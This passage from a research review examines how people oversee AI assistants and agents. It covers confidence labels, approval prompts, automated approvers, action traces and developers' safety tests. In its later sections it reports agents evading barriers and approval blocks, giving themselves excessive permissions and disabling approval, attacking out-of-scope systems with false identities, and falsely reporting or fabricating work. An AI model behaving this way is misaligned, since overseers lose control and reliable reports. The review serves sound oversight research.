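| Appropriate reliance (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows give odds rather than percentages, so a value of 1 means that people made the mistake as often as they avoided it. The third row measures overreliance among people who began with the right answer, and the fourth measures underreliance among people who began with a wrong one. Misleading labels increased both, especially underreliance. People mostly ignored correct advice when the AI expressed low confidence in it.

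Fregosi and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, but a simpler explanation is that people followed the labels. All the wrong advice in the right-hand column was given with high confidence, so 0.46 is also the paper's figure for high-confidence advice in general. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a misleading label from the effect of a high-confidence one. Participants also used a single AI whose labels were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, rather than one AI with good scores and another with bad ones.

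The helpful labels were more accurate than calibration requires, because high confidence always meant right advice and low confidence always meant wrong advice. A calibrated assistant that is 80% sure is still wrong one time in five, and people who follow its score will tend to accept those errors. An ordinary calibrated score would therefore probably produce a gain of less than 20 points. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may have affected the result.

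Participants rated advice with fitting labels (2.21 on a four-point scale) as slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.09). The difference between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was much larger. A developer who chose between assistants by user ratings would have a reason to favour the one that sounded more confident.

In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's decisions, apparently because people misread probabilities. If users tend to reject good advice, an inflated confidence score may offset that tendency. But it also misleads them about how likely the assistant is to be right, which would do the most harm when the advice is wrong and they have no other way to find out.

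### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots express doubt more often in phrases than in scores. "I'm not sure" was the most frequent hedge that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) collected from chat models, with 2,338 occurrences, compared with 748 for "I'm not entirely sure".

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

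This complicates the advice to avoid humanlike wording. Users may notice "I'm not sure" because it sounds like something a person would say. The phrase can accurately describe the system's uncertainty even if the system feels no doubt, whereas "I'm so sad the restaurant is full" gives users no comparable information about the system.

Hedging helps only if the assistant hedges more when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones, and adds "I'm not sure" to all of them. If this led users to reject another 10% of both the right and the wrong ones, they would avoid two more errors but lose eight good suggestions. In 2025, Bo and colleagues reported a related problem with the measures they tested, which reduced overreliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance.

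Since the medical experiment, researchers have looked more closely at how to express doubt. *U-Lens* (2026) describes work on how strong the wording is, whose point of view it takes and how much of the text it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on the last of these. The experiment marked uncertainty for single tokens (words or parts of words), for relations within the answer, or for the answer as a whole.

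Marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Readers may have taken the unmarked words as safe. If the party planner highlighted "thirty" as a doubtful figure, the user might correct it but not check the refund deadline because it had no highlight. Marking uncertain relations did not increase agreement, but people followed fewer links, did fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty marks. Marks on relations or on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but marks on tokens did not.

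Confident wording may also make people less critical of reasoning. Park and colleagues varied both the tone and the soundness of the moral reasoning. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the text used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% with neutral wording, and 40.5% with phrases such as "without doubt". The drop from neutral to confident wording was statistically significant. These figures appear to include reasoning with no planted flaw, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hidden some real errors. Readers' trust ratings barely changed with the tone, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

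### Making people think before they accept

Better information doesn't help users who don't read it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Doctors and pilots have long used such steps, including checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that require them to consider an alternative. An AI interface can withhold its advice until the user has given their own answer, or require a reason before the user can accept it.

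Buçinca and colleagues tested several such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that these steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that removes whatever annoys its users might therefore remove the steps that work best.

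The newer experiment by Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to plans, which many assistants now show before they start work. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or illogical step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing question if their group had one, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers read the feedback to see who had noticed the errors.

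One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan from choices that included a false one. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. For the party planner, the first exercise might bring out the assumption that thirty people are coming. The second might involve asking what would happen if the planner chose the venue before the date, which could be a good question but still leave the guess about attendance unnoticed.

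Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined changes, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had no forcing question. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any groups. According to the paper's summary, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the experiment shows only that it worked better than the other question. With 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit over no question.

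Doing both exercises gave no clear advantage over doing one. Participants who looked for assumptions were more likely to revise their rating than those with no forcing question, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for differences between individuals. People more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their minds, possibly because their first judgements were better or because they were used to accepting the output.

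The question about assumptions did not increase participants' reported mental workload, so a forcing step need not be exhausting. But participants thought the question about changes was more helpful, even though the group that answered it missed the most errors, so preference was again a poor guide to effectiveness.

The total time a forcing question takes depends on how often it appears. Suppose it takes 20 seconds and appears with each of 100 suggestions, 20 of which are wrong. If it cuts overreliance from 50% to 40% of the wrong suggestions, it prevents two errors and takes 33 minutes, or about 17 minutes per error prevented. That would be worthwhile for payments to strangers but far too long for misspelt names, so a designer would need to reserve the question for actions with serious consequences.

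The time spent answering a forcing question may also bring less benefit as the question becomes familiar. Participants saw forcing questions on only five tasks, in a session of about an hour. A user who has to name the planner's assumptions every day may learn to pick a plausible option without reading the plan, as can happen with approval prompts. An experiment over several weeks, with errors planted both early and late, could measure how quickly that happens.

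## Experiments on supervising and stopping an agent

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge a single answer, but an agent's user has more to judge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a programmer using a coding agent has to decide both whether to allow the actions it takes along the way and whether the finished code is right. Similarly, the party planner's user has to decide whether to let a payment go out, and later whether the booking is what they wanted. In recent experiments, people have done badly at both kinds of decision.

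### Finished work with a hidden error

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people, one of whom said they started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether people look for errors without first coming across one, and how long the effect of finding one lasts.

Thirty-six people who knew some Python each did six short programming tasks, such as totalling members' charges and refunds, with a coding agent that wrote the code. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent, but they could hand it in only after it passed automatic checks. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In the other two it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. Everyone was warned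 in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects and missed the other 43, an overreliance rate of 61%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for resolved defects than for missed ones.

Most of them had checked something. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

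| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages.)

In the task about charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Charging a member and refunding the same amount would expose the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily expose it. In five attempts, participants had the evidence on their screen and did not see what it meant. Nearly all of these people did check the work, so a reminder to check would have helped few of them, and they instead needed help deciding what to test.

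Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slowing people down would make them catch more. Those who succeeded also spent more of their time without typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

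The overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of twelve people resolved the refund error, but only one of twelve noticed that the agent's code merged classes that ran back to back. More skilled programmers also did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

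Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to relax them. This would fit the interviews, but the 1 in 11 comes from only six people. Participants also resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure, so 50% straight after one is only a modest rise, and most of the contrast comes from the low rate in the smallest group. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

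A larger change came halfway through, after three tasks, when participants saw how their solutions had turned out. Their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they more often recognised the defect. Seeing their mistakes may have taught them where to look, or they may have improved with practice. The experiment can't separate the two because everyone saw the results. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 before and 4.09 after.

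### Approving one command after another

An approval prompt interrupts other work, and most people answer it quickly, whereas a programmer reviewing finished code can take ten minutes over it. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

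Only 143 of them refused, which gives the 13.6% catch rate in the calculation about the $500 deposit. The 5% in that calculation is for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time.

This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about why. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% in the share who didn't approve it compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Approval fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

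*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is an observational study of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. They may have had good reason to trust the agents more. The proposed changes stayed about the same size, which suggests that they were not getting easier to review, but size is a poor measure of how many errors the code contained.

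The testers may also have failed because they did not understand what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports of damaged files, finds that prompts typically show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine even if the script deletes everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. Anthropic's study did not compare prompts, so we don't know how many more testers would have refused if theirs had read "This will permanently delete 4,000 files".

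The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that nothing in the test environment mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, which would make the real catch rate lower. The result also depends on the choice of commands. Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and gained from a poor human result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated approver.

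### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated approver, a second model that reviews Claude Code's actions in the user's place. The approver blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how the system works. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run without review, as do edits inside the user's project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The approver reviews everything else. It checks each action against the user's request and a set of rules, such as those against destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it. When the approver blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After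 three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user to decide.

If the party planner had such an approver, it could look up menus without review. A request to "find a venue" would probably not authorize it to pay a deposit, because the user had asked only for a search.

The review starts with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

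| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more excessive actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It is also hard for people to judge what a user has agreed to. Someone who tells an assistant to "sort out the party" may or may not mean that it can spend $500.

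The approver missed 17% of the 52 real cases and 11% of the planted commands, but these figures don't show that it improved between March and August. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two sets also differ in kind, since Anthropic chose the planted commands to be clearly dangerous, whereas in the real cases agents were trying to help and went too far.

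The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so an attentive person had caught some of them. Anthropic acknowledged in March that the approver is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August study doesn't refute this, because it compared the approver with ordinary testers rather than careful reviewers.

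Requiring both kinds of approval would have added very little in the August study. The testers refused only six commands that the approver allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the approver alone. A person who reads the prompts carefully could stop more, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the approver with artificial examples designed to defeat it. The approver missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Because the examples were built to defeat it, neither figure predicts how often it fails in ordinary work. The August article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the approver refused during the experiment, so we can't compare their underreliance.

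### Finding errors in the agent's record

An automated approver is of little help with errors that aren't dangerous, like a wrong guess about the number of guests. The user has to find these in the action trace, the agent's record of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to present this trace. Each of their three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

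In the first study, participants used the agent with its ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. Several participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, which made it hard to catch up after doing something else.

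The second study compared three shorter presentations. "Flowchart" showed the main steps as boxes joined by arrows. "Citation" was a brief written account with links to screenshots. "Specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. For the party planner, it might list "room for all guests" as a requirement and "thirty people are coming" as an assumption.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
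|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants could also say that they had too little information to decide, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Participants did best with the specification, but each presentation had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. The participants' comments are more informative than these results. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed logical. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent made a mistake in carrying it out.

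For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant part of the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The first two rows below follow from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

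| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting right answers. Overreliance was 46% with either interface. With the new interface, people found errors faster but were more confident when they missed one.

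The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand, and they followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the party planner misread the restaurant's terms, the user would see a tick beside "deposit is refundable". A checklist might work better if separate software confirmed each item, but the researchers did not test this.

The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real improvement in detection, and even the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Few people would do that at home, so the design of the trace might matter more there.

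### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied when users choose to interrupt an agent, whereas in the experiments above, people judged an agent's work after it had finished or at a moment the software chose. In this study, twenty people each did twenty web tasks with an agent that highlighted every action before taking it. Half the tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. They could pause the agent or take over at any time.

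The resulting collection covers 400 tasks. The researchers report 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 user actions, but their per-task averages imply only about 500 user actions, so the totals may be unreliable.

Participants stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself. Sometimes users realized from its choices that they had left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Sometimes a web page was too complicated for the agent, or users took over early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Users may therefore interrupt an agent that hasn't failed, because they may not know that they care about the noise level in a restaurant until they see the planner choosing a loud one.

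The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they handed control back.

| Pattern | When the user steps in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent finishes the task |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The user tends to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | User and agent alternate |
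| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The user hands control back |

The sorting method was set to produce four patterns, so that number isn't a finding, and twenty people, all in their twenties, can't represent users in general. The patterns are still useful for design. Someone who takes over late needs to know exactly what the agent has already done, and a collaborative user needs a quick way to correct one detail and let the agent continue.

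Huq and colleagues next trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user was about to intervene. An agent that could predict this well enough could ask the user when an intervention seemed likely and otherwise carry on. The test covered 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them.

| Predictor | Correct predictions | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
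| Always predict "no" | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Best specially trained model | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 21 | 74 |

The best trained model was right no more often than a rule of never interrupting, which is usually right because most steps need no intervention. The model correctly flagged eight steps that needed intervention but also raised eight false alarms. A general-purpose model from Google caught far more but would have interrupted the user too often. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points is over untrained versions of the same models, which did much worse than never interrupting. All the models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones might predict better.

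The models learn to predict when users step in, which is not always when they should. If a user fails to notice that the agent has guessed the number of guests, the training data record that moment as one where the agent was right to carry on. Even a perfect predictor would therefore not flag the errors that users overlook.

In a final study, sixteen people used an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted they would step in. Their ratings on effort, speed, sense of control and fit with their preferences averaged 36.8% higher than those the original twenty participants gave the earlier agent. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier agent, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two agents. The ratings suggest that people like fewer interruptions, which is a real benefit, but the researchers didn't report whether users also caught more errors.

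### Detecting errors and feeling in control

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured what users blocked and how much control they felt they had. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

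One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
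|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the prompts arrived. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, the user had approved 133. Yet participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

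The automated review in this experiment flagged all seven unrequested actions, but users then approved 46% of them. An accurate warning protects users much less if it only produces another approval prompt. Claude Code's approver instead blocks a flagged action and usually makes the agent look for another way.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In every group, more than four in five participants who saw a prompt to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome that call. The groups rank in the same order when this prompt is excluded, with approval rates of 32% for people asked to approve every action, 40% for those with automated review and 61% for those who wrote their own rules. The simulation involved no real money or messages, and 18 prompts are too few to produce much fatigue. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without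 random assignment, and the difference between the rule-writing and automated-review groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Among the designs in these experiments, only the automated approver clearly increased the number of dangerous actions blocked. It took the decision away from the user, so the result is evidence of better protection, not better supervision. The checklist of requirements made people more confident but didn't reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. People gave better ratings to the agent that predicted interruptions, but there is no evidence about its effect on errors. Rules that people wrote themselves left them feeling in control but blocked less.

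Showing users how their earlier work turned out is the best lead for improving their own judgement. In one experiment, the share of defects that programmers resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw such results. Repeating the experiment while withholding the results from half the participants would show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from practice.

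## Tests of whether assistants ask, stop and report truthfully

People overlook many of an agent's mistakes, so it matters how often the agent makes them and whether it reports them. Developers and outside researchers test this by giving assistants prepared tasks and scoring what they do, usually with no real user present. Most recent figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's are the easiest to follow over time because the company has reported since January 2025 how often its agents ask for confirmation. Outside researchers run fewer tests, and their results are sometimes less favorable.

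### Asking before acting

Operator, OpenAI's first widely known agent of this kind, used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial, run before the company added safeguards, in which Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 everyday tasks such as shopping and managing email. Eight were easy to reverse, but five were harder to undo or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

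OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before finishing anything that affected the outside world. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces the instructions, which told Operator to confirm purchases, deletions and messages with the user, but not intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. The party planner would fill in the booking form without asking and stop before paying the deposit. On sensitive websites such as email, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

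The usual measure is confirmation recall:

Confirmation recall = risky actions the agent asked about ÷ risky actions it should have asked about

| System | All risky actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Operator's figure comes from 607 tasks in 20 categories. The other rows come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The overall rate has barely moved, but OpenAI may have changed the tasks between reports. It also considered the 91% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted some confirmations as missing. An agent with 98% recall sends one high-stakes message in fifty without asking.

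Recall doesn't penalise needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but soon exhaust its user's attention. It also doesn't measure whether the user's answer helps. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. That is so close to the 92% recall that OpenAI seems to have assumed users spot every error. If users caught only 13.6% of the mistakes they were asked about, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, confirmations with 92% recall would stop about 12.5% of all mistakes.

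The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. It reports how often agents caused unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces, a measure closer to what users care about. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and each task had at least one safe way to do it. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions on when to ask.

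| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(Some rows exceed the total, presumably because each counts only tasks where that outcome was possible.)

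The policy cut unauthorised transactions by four-fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and by a little over a third for Astra, which was already more careful without it. Both models still made some unauthorised transactions, although GPT-5.5 had earlier scored 100% for confirming financial transactions. A perfect score on clear cases is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles ambiguous ones, such as whether "sort out the party" includes paying a deposit.

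An agent can also ask for permission and then go ahead without waiting for an answer, which a test that checks only whether it asks would miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises before its release. According to OpenAI, Astra often asked for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, Astra identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

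### Staying within the request

Suppose a restaurant's website refuses bookings for more than twenty people, so the party-planning assistant books two tables of fifteen under different names. It has done what the user wanted, but by evading a rule the user might have respected. OpenAI tests for this by putting a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, in the way of an office task. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

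A similar test used Auto-review, a second model that blocks risky commands in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's automated approver does much the same in Claude Code. After Auto-review refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned from them.

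Prepared tests can miss problems that arise in ordinary work, so OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue from there. Another model simulated file and tool responses. A monitor rated each continuation for severity. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission.

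GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above and Astra 34, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. In one of Astra's cases, an employee wanted an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, switched off approval for individual actions without the employee's agreement, and scheduled it to run.

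Agents also commonly overreach when cleaning up after a task. An agent asked to undo its own changes should not alter edits the user made in the meantime. In OpenAI's tests of long sessions, GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work 57% of the time and reversed its own changes perfectly 52% of the time. The figures for GPT-5.4, the previous model, were 53% and 18%. An undo button that relied on the agent's own cleanup would therefore have been a poor safeguard in April 2026.

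Agents that run for weeks must track several permissions at once. "Dots", the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in late September, run on Astra and handle recurring work across email, text messages and other services. In one test, a dot received an initial task, several related ones and a final one, and had to infer from context what each allowed. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. An agent planning a party might similarly take a guest's medical details, which it needed for the menu, and include them in a message to the whole group. OpenAI saw no severe breaches in the test.

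The outside evidence is less reassuring. In AISI's hacking exercises, internet access appeared to be available by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the exercise, and even created false identities to win over their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed. Most users, however, would not think to forbid something so far from their request.

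In a different hacking test, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target in some very hard exercises. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services, so Astra's zero doesn't establish that it would respect every limit elsewhere. In September 2026 the company reportedly shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests of this kind.

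### Reporting what it did

Users who can't watch every step depend on the assistant's final report. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model difficult coding tasks, chosen to elicit misreporting, and checks whether it falsely claims to have completed an action, used a tool, verified a result or left work running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra. The company ran the test without the instructions that normally discourage such claims in its products, so neither model's rate predicts how often users will see false claims.

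In a simpler test, the model gets a question that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention the problem. In the latest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and Astra 1.6%. A party-planning assistant would fail if it described a restaurant's refund terms without telling the user it couldn't look them up. The test only checks whether the model mentions the problem, so a model could pass even if it then guessed the terms.

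Milder exaggeration is much more common than outright invention. In the simulation of employees' work, the monitor gave 13.6% of Astra's tasks a low-severity flag, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover several kinds of behaviour, and OpenAI's typical examples are overstated confidence and premature claims of success. The monitor is a model and may be wrong, but a rate of about one task in seven is high enough for users to encounter such behaviour regularly.

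Apollo Research, the company that attacked Anthropic's approver, also had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. A user who asks "Are you sure?" therefore can't treat the answer as an independent check. (Real agents have also made false reports outside the laboratory.)

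### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers measure calibration by asking a model for a confidence level with each answer, grouping answers with similar levels, and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. They then combine the differences into a single figure, the calibration error. Squaring the differences first gives large ones more weight.

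*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures both accuracy and calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89 percentage points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered 25.3% correctly, with an error of 50 points. Both models were heavily overconfident. The organisers kept only questions that earlier models had got wrong, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on everyday questions. Current models answer far more of the questions correctly.

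Training can damage a model's calibration. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were correct. The final stage of training, which made the model more useful as an assistant, increased the average gap from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Scoring rules offer one explanation of why models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering is then worth

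p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure does better to admit that it doesn't know. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, but the argument is a calculation that anyone can check.

Calibration on exam questions may not carry over to actions. The rule for deciding when to interrupt a user depends on the probability that the user wants a particular action, such as paying a deposit, and academic questions don't measure that. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well, since they tend to follow a confident label whether or not the confidence is justified.

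### Whether displayed reasoning produced the answer

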